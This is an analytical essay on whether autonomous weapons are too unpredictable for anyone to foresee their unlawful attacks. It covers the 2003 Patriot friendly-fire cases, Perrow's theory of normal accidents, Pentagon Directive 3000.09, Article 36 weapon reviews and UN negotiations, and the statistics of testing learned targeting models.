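The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and their equipment had received no reply to its identification signal. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They didn't know that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, and neither did the airmen, because some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

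The ministry describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. People still decided to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and taught them more about generic threats than about false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

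The crew could hardly have foreseen the error, but other people could have foreseen much of it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also noted that, with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns on average.

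The board also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for this war. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles amid those 41,000 flights. As in the example of the road with few tanks, even a low false-alarm rate matters when nearly everything in view is friendly. Someone who had combined the exercise results with the flight schedule could have warned that the Patriots would probably shoot at a friendly aircraft, but could not have predicted which one.

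In the other shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, until the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary doesn't explain the original mistake.

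Scharre, who relies partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, gives a different account of whether anybody ordered the launch. In his account, the Patriot detected a missile that wasn't there, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator then switched the battery to "ready", not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire by itself, and the missile it launched may have homed in on the jet because the jet happened to be nearby. The Defense Science Board says that there is often too little data on these incidents to establish the exact causes, so people may be unable to explain a system's unexpected behaviour even afterwards, and even when no neural network is involved.

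But this kind of failure is now familiar. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 after identifying it as a Houthi cruise missile, according to the Navy investigation reported in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Killing one's own pilots by mistake is not the kind of unlawful act the premise is about, but the same confusion can kill civilians, as it did in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board.

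### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system that seem unrelated can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene.

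His main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

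Engineers could have imagined each of these faults separately. But a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to think through.

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons will have accidents of this kind because their software is complex and often nobody will be able to stop them in time. He worries especially about many weapons failing at once, because every copy of a weapon has the same flaw, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. He also thinks that designers may be unable to estimate how often such accidents will happen. For example, when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates of the risk per flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close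 to the engineers' estimate.

This doesn't commit Scharre to the unpredictability premise. He calls it a common misunderstanding that complex autonomous systems are "unpredictable". He thinks they may well be predictable under most conditions, but that this is difficult to confirm for all conditions. The claim that an accident is inevitable over a long enough period is also weaker than it sounds, because even a small risk on each use becomes a near certainty over enough uses, as with the munition's wrong targets. This is true of artillery too, and an accident that is bound to happen is in one sense easy to foresee. Perrow adds a reason to doubt our estimates of the risk and our lists of failure modes. His theory is hard to refute, though, since its defenders can always say that a system with a good safety record hasn't been running for long enough.

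*Machine Failing* (2024), which studies cases including the Patriot and Vincennes, argues that Perrow's approach neglects how armies acquire software. Contractors often write it with little advice from the soldiers who will use it, and a decision made decades earlier can contribute to an accident. Software designers have more time to foresee an accident than a crew with one minute to decide. The people who set the Patriot's criteria could have asked whether a friendly jet coming in to land would meet them.

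### Smaller envelopes and more time

Perrow's theory also suggests how to reduce such surprises. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose likely position the operator already knows. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a fault that made them attack a civilian transmitter, HARM could attack one only if it came into the missile's narrow view during that short flight, while the Harpy would have hours to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the error until it had fired them all. A smaller operating envelope therefore reduces the number of unexpected encounters and the damage.

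*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, goes further, arguing that common fears about these weapons overlook the larger process within which armies use force. It rates the real risk of the feared problems causing civilian casualties and friendly fire as low. This is reassuring only to the extent that the process works. Published return routes, an identification system and rules of engagement were all supposed to protect the Tornado, and all of them failed on the same night.

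Some organisations run dangerous machines very safely. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many armies could maintain such discipline for all their autonomous weapons.

The Patriot cases give mixed evidence on whether fewer links between systems would also help. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, the batteries' reports to one another reinforced the mistake. In the Tornado case, the inquiry thought that better communications would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. In Perrow's terms, the links in the F/A-18 case tightened the coupling because they passed on a conclusion that other people quickly acted on. Better links in the Tornado case would not have done so, because they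 would have given the crew something to check its conclusion against.

A single munition of the kind described earlier has few opportunities for emergent behaviour. It doesn't learn in use or exchange data with others, it attacks only once, and testers can try out the complete system over farmland. If the army links twelve of them, the testers have to test all twelve together, and then test sixty together if the army later wants that many. If the enemy has autonomous weapons that react to the munitions, the testers can test only against a guess at how those weapons behave. The deployer would then have to rely on limits that hold however the enemy's weapons react, such as the one-hour time limit and the number of munitions she launches.

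## Rules that demand predictable behaviour before fielding

Testing sixty munitions together takes time and money, and an army in a hurry might prefer to skip it, but some armies have rules that require it. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and most countries have joined a treaty that requires them to check whether new weapons are lawful. A defender of autonomous weapons can use such rules to answer the unpredictability premise without a theory of how neural networks or swarms behave.

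### The case for relying on the rules

Suppose the rules forbid an army to field the munition until testers have established that it behaves as people expect. If they have, they can tell the deployer how often it hits the wrong object and which objects it tends to confuse, so she can foresee the risks. If the army fields it untested or despite poor results, somebody has broken the rules and can be identified from a signed form. The defender therefore argues that the premise that nobody can foresee these weapons' unlawful acts applies to no actual cases, since weapons that meet the standards are predictable enough and any others are in the field only because identifiable people wrongly put them there.

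This is a problem for critics, because any evidence they find that a weapon is unpredictable also helps to show that nobody should have approved it. The reply allows for imperfect weapons. A munition that hits the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks could meet the standards, as long as the testers know the error rate and tell the deployer. But the reply assumes that the rules demand predictability, that weapons which pass are predictable, and that armies follow the rules.

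### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive is among the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them, but it requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator what to do.

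The words "as anticipated" are close to what the reply needs, since they compare the weapon's behaviour with people's expectations. The mention of adaptive enemies would cover the Marines and their cardboard box. But the directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence. It requires the services to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An army could achieve the lowest possible risk only by never attacking. So a munition that hits the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks might pass, and so might one that does so in 10 per cent, if officials thought the mission important enough. The deployer could foresee either munition's errors if she knew which one she was using.

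Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which for the twelve linked munitions would presumably mean flying them together. If a weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Before fielding, officials must verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. The drafters evidently expected that even a well-tested weapon would sometimes surprise its users.

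The directive's rules on retesting use the idea of an operating state. The munition might have three: searching, diving and disarmed. A "state transition matrix" records which state can follow which:

| From | To searching | To diving | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | yes | yes |
| Diving | no | – | no |
| Disarmed | no | no | – |

Suppose engineers now let the munition break off a dive and resume its search if the score falls below 0.9. This changes one "no" in the table to a "yes" without adding a new state, and lets the munition dive at several vehicles in turn until it finds one to hit. After a change like this, the Pentagon's test director may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. If the engineers had added a new state, such as waiting for a second look, the director could have ordered tests of how the munition behaves in that state.

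Retraining the recognition model leaves the table unchanged, even though the retrained model may classify tractors differently. The directive requires tests after any change to make sure that "critical safety features" still work, but the people who apply the rule decide whether the error rate for farm vehicles counts as a safety feature. The Congressional Research Service reads the duty more broadly, as requiring testers to check that a weapon changed by machine learning can still operate as intended. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the place of use, such as snowfall, that call for more tests.

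The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Read strictly, this could exclude a learned model whose scores nobody can explain. But the directive asks only for "appropriate" design, in proportion to the damage a mistake could do. Engineers could argue that good records of the training data and test results are enough.

### Approvals, exemptions and waivers

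Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that operators and commanders have training that lets them understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, so whoever deploys it should learn at least roughly what the testers found.

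An approval covers what the officials reviewed. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside that approval, the weapon needs a new review. Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, so a commander who sent the munition over a snowy town would break the directive.

Some weapons don't need the senior review. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend a base, vehicle or ship with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they are meant to target objects and not people. These weapons still have to go through testing. The Pentagon may exempt them because armies have decades of experience with such defences. But a Patriot battery guarding a base against incoming missiles would probably qualify, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

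The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the requirement for six signatures but not the duty to test, which another part of the directive imposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. So even when the Pentagon fields a weapon in a rush, a particular official has decided to allow it.

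### The law on new and indiscriminate weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has wider reach than any national policy. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

Military lawyers usually carry out these reviews. They ask whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. They must rely on engineers to answer the last question, because a munition's specification doesn't show how often the weapon will mistake a tractor for a tank. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers have to consider only the weapon's normal, expected use, not every way someone could misuse it.

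The Protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A disease that spreads from soldiers to civilians is a common example. Another is the V-2 rocket, which the Germans could aim at London but not at any particular target there. An autonomous weapon whose choice of targets nobody could predict would belong in the same category.

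A 2 per cent error rate over farmland would not make the munition inherently indiscriminate. On the road with few tanks, however, 68 per cent of its attacks would hit civilians, so using it there would be indiscriminate. Because Article 36 covers prohibitions that apply in only some circumstances, a reviewer should approve the munition for farmland and forbid its use over civilian traffic.

The Protocol also forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. An officer with no idea what a weapon will do near a village cannot make this comparison. If every autonomous weapon were too unpredictable for anyone to foresee its unlawful acts, it would be hard to see how anyone could lawfully use one near civilians. This doesn't refute the premise, but armies that obey the law would keep any weapon that unpredictable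 well away from civilians.

It is hard to know which armies those are. Only a small minority of the Protocol's members are known to review their weapons systematically, and no international body checks the results. Israel and Turkey, whose companies make the Harop and the Kargu-2 respectively, never joined the Protocol. Neither did the United States, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. The ban on indiscriminate weapons binds all states as customary law, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons does too.

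### The Red Cross and the UN drafts

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would go further than existing law. Since 2021 the organisation has defined these as weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because the definition covers use as well as design, the same weapon might be acceptable over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago but prohibited over a market town.

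It is less clear how the word "explained" would apply to a frozen model with a well-known error rate. Testers can explain the "effect" quite well if it means the general pattern of attacks, but perhaps no one can if it means the attack on one tractor.

Diplomats have been working on similar wording for several years. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and revises a draft of possible rules. The draft's section on human control once required the weapons to be "adequately predictable". By December 2025 the phrase was gone from that section, but in 2026 it was still in the section on a weapon's life cycle, from design to use.

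Moving the requirement from the provisions on human control to those on the life cycle suggests a shift in the duty, from what the commander can anticipate in a particular attack towards what designers and testers establish beforehand. In UNIDIR's terms, the move emphasised technical predictability at the expense of operational predictability.

Even the later version may have been deleted. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts") relays a Washington Post account of the session that ended on 4 September 2026, based on three people familiar with the closed talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent about 15 hours removing requirements from the draft, including that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human check targets chosen by AI before an attack. Small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The US State Department, the Russian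 foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the Post's questions, so the account rests on the Post's sources and documents.

The convention's review conference followed in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference reached a much weaker agreement, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

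Deleting a word from an advisory draft doesn't make any weapon less predictable or change the ban on indiscriminate weapons. But there is no worldwide agreement on a predictability standard for autonomous weapons. The nearest thing is a non-binding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses, and for checks that systems that keep learning have not lost their safety features.

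### Weapons that pass and still surprise people

The reply also has a logical weakness, which would remain even if every country adopted the American directive. Saying that a weapon "meets the standards" can mean that it actually functions as anticipated. In that case it is predictable by definition, but the person deploying it can't tell whether it meets the standards. The phrase can also mean that officials tested and approved the weapon, which the deployer can check, but the officials may have been wrong.

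Suppose an army reviews 20 autonomous weapons, of which 15 would behave in war as people expect and 5 would not. The review approves 14 of the 15 good ones and mistakenly lets through 1 of the 5 bad ones. A deployer who has one of the 15 approved weapons then has about a 7 per cent chance of holding one that will surprise her:

1 / (14 + 1) ≈ 0.07.

If a hastier review approves 3 of the 5, the chance rises to 3 in 17, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how much tests can reveal. But as long as reviews mistakenly approve some weapons, a weapon that honest people tested carefully can still commit an unlawful act nobody expected. The defender considers only predictable weapons and wrongly fielded ones, and so omits this case, in which a responsibility gap could arise.

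The unpredictability premise can still be true of weapons that are wrongly fielded. Suppose the army skips the tests and gives the munition to a lieutenant, who sends it over a farm. She cannot foresee the attack on the tractor, and neither can anyone else if nobody knows how the munition behaves. The official who skipped the tests may be to blame, which would answer the fourth step of the argument, but that doesn't make the weapon predictable. Whether that official's knowledge of the risk amounts to foreseeing the attack is a separate question.

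The reply therefore succeeds against the premise that all autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee their unlawful acts, because a single well-tested weapon with an informed deployer would refute it. The defender can answer the weaker claim that some autonomous weapons in use are unpredictable only by saying that those weapons shouldn't have been fielded. That answer is reassuring only if armies follow their rules most of the time.

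### Whether the Pentagon follows its rules

Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies the review. Nine months after the directive was revised, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon wouldn't discuss how it was applying the review to particular weapons. The Pentagon had become little more open by the time of DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It has to give Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but the public doesn't know how many weapons have passed the review or how many have failed. The number of failures would be better evidence of how strict the review is.

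KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool with AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

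These answers relate only indirectly to the directive. The principles in the survey come from a 2021 memo that the investigators' director, Alissa Czyz, described as something less than an instruction. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and included some in early stages and some that were not weapons. Still, the directive requires that AI in weapons be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, and that someone monitor a weapon for changes after fielding. An official who doesn't know whether monitoring is planned may be working on a system that nobody will monitor. The division that manages education on the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions.

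### Rules under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires testing, and it requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

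That list does not include predictability, but reliability and robustness cover part of it. The order defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, so a reliable weapon would be predictable within its operating envelope. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones, which is difficult for a model in conditions missing from its training data, such as snow. If the new directive actually required weapons to meet these definitions, it could be stricter than the old one.

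In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding or compressed testing. Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, and said foreign adversaries might trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons to damage American relations with host countries.

Ninety days from the order was 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to the Washington Post account that RTVI relays. A new version could widen the rules as well as loosen them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, not only the drone that carries the explosive. That definition would bring more systems under review.

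The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, NDTV reports. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on relying on AI but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the "unprecedented coercive actions" the Pentagon took against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

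A testing rule also needs people to carry it out. The directive relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides when changes to a weapon require new tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, which meant losing nearly two-thirds of its civilian staff. The services run most tests, so testing can continue, but fewer independent people are left to notice when a test was too easy. In the earlier example, that is how a review lets through three bad weapons instead of one.

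A Senate panel approved a bill in 2026 that would write the review into law. If passed, it would prevent the Pentagon from removing the review by rewriting its own directive, but panel approval is an early step. Existing laws mostly require the Pentagon to inform Congress. For instance, it must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been speeding up approvals for counter-drone systems, which range from passive sensors to guns. Hegseth signed a memo on them on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim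 approval while the longer-term paperwork continues.

An official who refuses a request to use such a system must sign an explanation and send it to a counter-drone task force. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected version also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with one of the Pentagon's lawyers.

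The memo doesn't abolish any of the directive's tests, and the Pentagon denies that it authorises anyone to break the law or compromise safety, in an announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Many of these systems aren't autonomous weapons, and a supervised gun that defends a base against drones would usually be exempt from the senior review anyway. Delay is also risky, because a drone can kill people whom a gun still awaiting approval would have protected. But an official who doubts a weapon now has to explain more than before, and important doubts are often hard to put in writing within a few days.

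Reusing another unit's test results is sensible when the conditions match. The memo directs officials to reuse them for commanders who face the same threat, but a gun's mistakes also depend on what else is in the sky. Tests at a desert base with no civilian aircraft nearby would show how well the gun hits small drones, but very little about what it does beside a busy airport.

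## How much foresight testing can give

A commander at that busy airport would still learn something from the desert tests, and statisticians can calculate how much a clean test record proves about the conditions it came from. Suppose testers launch the munition over farmland n times and it never attacks a wrong object. If its true failure rate is p, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a weapon with failure rate p to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

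(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of trials that will do:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 per cent this comes to 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers.

Testers who get this result say that they are 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. They mean that a munition with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would have failed the test at least 95 times out of 100. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the munition is that good, which would also depend on how many bad munitions the factory makes. The invented munition, which hits the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks, would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. But a good munition would often fail too, since one with a failure rate of 0.5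 per cent would pass only 22 per cent of the time. Testers can allow one failure at the same confidence if they run 473 trials.

The trials have to be independent. Because the munition's model is frozen, flying it past the same parked tractor 299 times would show little more than flying it past once. The trials must also cover the conditions of use in roughly the proportions the weapon will meet them, so flights without errors in June are little evidence of how it will perform in January snow. The weapon must also stay unchanged, so if engineers retrain the model, the count of trials strictly goes back to zero.

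The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls test results only a "snapshot" when a weapon learns in use. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change people might barely notice. Foresight from testing also depends on the weapon behaving the same way in tests as in war, which is a fair assumption for the munition's small network but not for every recent AI model.

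### When the conditions multiply

Suppose the army wants to use the munition not only in dry daylight, and testers list six conditions that might affect it: light, weather, ground cover, altitude, camera angle and traffic. If each has four levels, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Running 299 trials in each would take about 1.2 million flights, or more than 33 years at a hundred flights a day.

Real lists of conditions are longer. The Department of Defense names ten factors for weather alone, and thinks an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. If each condition has four levels, 15 conditions produce more than a billion combinations and 20 produce more than a trillion.

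Testers could put an upper limit on the average failure rate with 299 flights drawn at random from all the combinations, rather than 299 of each, but they could miss a combination in which the munition always fails. Suppose it always attacks the wrong object in one combination, which includes snow and a low sun, and never in the other 4,095. If all combinations are equally common, the average failure rate is about 0.02 per cent, and 299 random flights have a 93 per cent chance of missing the bad combination. But if a deployer launches on a day when all six conditions match that combination, any attack her munition makes will be on a wrong object, and so will any attack by the other copies along that front.

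### Getting more from fewer flights

Designed experiments vary several conditions at once according to a plan. The six conditions give 240 pairs of levels, such as snow with a low sun, and about twenty well-chosen flights can include every pair at least once. Sixty-four flights can include every set of three. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, names this method, combinatorial testing, as one technique for testers to use. It works well for a fault that appears whenever two particular conditions occur together. But one flight per pair can't measure a failure rate, and 64 flights would probably miss a fault that needs a particular combination of all six conditions.

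Testers can also estimate results for conditions they didn't try. If the munition wrongly attacks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles at noon and 3 per cent at dusk, they might estimate 2 per cent for the late afternoon. This assumes that performance changes smoothly. A physical machine's performance sometimes changes abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect such changes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that for most learned models no theory predicts where the abrupt changes are, and that they may occur throughout the range, not only at its edges. Designed experiments therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are, and to miss their worst behaviour.

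Simulators make large numbers of trials practical. If a simulated attack takes one second, a single computer can run all 1.2 million in two weeks. A simulator can run the munition's actual software on artificial images, which engineers call software-in-the-loop testing. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they put the real processor on a bench and feed it simulated signals. Testers can also fly a real munition over a real field and add simulated tanks to its camera image.

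Those trials measure the failure rate only in the simulator. To find out whether the real munition fails at the same rate, testers have to fly some of the same scenes for real. Suppose the real and simulated munitions do the same thing in all 299 scenes compared. By the formula above, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the two would disagree in fewer than 1 per cent of scenes. But even if a million simulated attacks were flawless, the real munition could still fail in almost 1 per cent of attacks, because its failures might all be in scenes that the simulator gets wrong. Unless engineers have other grounds for trusting the simulator, the number of real flights limits what they can prove. The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement for them.

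Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. Suppose a simulated tractor scores 0.82. A search program tries raising the boom slightly, moving the sun, or turning the tractor, keeps whichever change increases the score most, and repeats. If the score passes 0.9, the program has found a failure that random flights might have missed for years. The Department of Defense recommends searches like this for finding worst cases. They show that a failure can happen, but not how often it will. A search that finds nothing may also have missed a failure.

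Engineers can sometimes replace the search with a proof if the question is narrow. For example, they might prove that no change in brightness below a certain size would push one particular picture's score above 0.9. They can't prove the same about tractors in general, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a tractor.

### What the Pentagon's testers say they cannot yet do

The December 2024 manual focuses on models that, like the munition's, learned from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and models trained by trial and error until test procedures for them mature. For the models it covers, testers must keep test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Each testing agency defines how much of this data is enough.

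The two guidebooks are newer but no more optimistic. In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also says that errors in learned models don't fit the usual failure-rate statistics, which engineers developed for parts that wear out. The trial formula partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require a theory of why failures happen, but the trials must still represent the conditions of use. In the guidebook on autonomous systems, the department says that requirements are often too vague to test. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated Department of Defense page from the same office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

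The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that a good technical score may also be a poor guide to performance in the field. The Pentagon's AI guidebook illustrates this with a hypothetical chemical weapons alarm. If the alarm's makers are paid a bonus for missing as few attacks as possible, training will produce an alarm that goes off too often for soldiers to use.

Other problems are organisational. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practice on involving testers early, testing repeatedly and asking users for feedback. The GAO made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

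The cuts to the operational test office have since made independent checks harder. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the office had regained some authorised civilian positions but still had about half as many as before the cuts. The number of weapon programmes under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Some remaining staff now oversee programmes outside their expertise, and troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A better-staffed office might find such shortfalls and warn the deployers.

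### Failures nobody has thought of

It is harder for testers to think of tractors with booms as a possible problem than to measure the problem once they suspect it. If they show the munition's model 299 different tractors with booms and none scores above 0.9, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such tractors would score above 0.9.

A failure mode that occurs in a fraction q of attacks will appear at least once in n trials with probability

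1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Testers need 29,956 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 attacks. But they can calculate this number only if they know how often the problem occurs, and nobody knows that for a problem nobody has thought of. However many trials they run, they could still miss a rarer problem.

Rare failure modes would matter less if there were only a few. Suppose the munition has a hundred, each occurring once in 10,000 attacks. Together they cause it to fail in 1 per cent of attacks. In 299 trials the testers should expect about three failures, probably of three different kinds. They would then know the failure rate roughly, but 97 of the hundred failure modes would remain undiscovered.

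In 1953 I. J. Good published a formula for estimating how much remains undiscovered, and he credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next trial will reveal something of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Here that is 3/299, or about 1 per cent. So the testers can estimate how often unfamiliar failures will happen while conditions stay the same. But they can't use the formula to learn whether those failures involve ambulances or bus shelters, and a deployer can't avoid a danger if she knows only its probability. An enemy who discovers one of the rare failure modes can also trigger it often.

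### Bounding the weapon instead of predicting it

A deployer doesn't need some of these predictions if she limits what the model's mistakes can do. Whatever scores the munition's model produces, the munition stays within its square, disarms itself after an hour and attacks only once. She can therefore foresee that there will be at most one explosion, somewhere in those 81 square kilometres, within the hour. These limits are enforced by a satellite receiver, a clock, some short code that people can read, and a warhead that works only once. The time limit also means that her knowledge of the square can't become more than an hour out of date while the munition is armed.

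Limiting the type of target works less well, because the learned model applies this limit. The munition is already restricted to armoured vehicles when it dives at the tractor. Engineers could add the handwritten rule about heat, length and movement, and let the munition attack only when the rule and the model agree. This would prevent an attack on a cold bus shelter that the model misidentifies because of its shadow, but not on a warm, moving tractor of the right length.

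Run-time assurance software checks a learned model during operation and can override it. In the version the Department of Defense describes, a monitor checks the machine's state and the model's proposed action. If the monitor classifies the model as unreliable in that situation, it switches to a simpler controller that performs less well but is more dependable.

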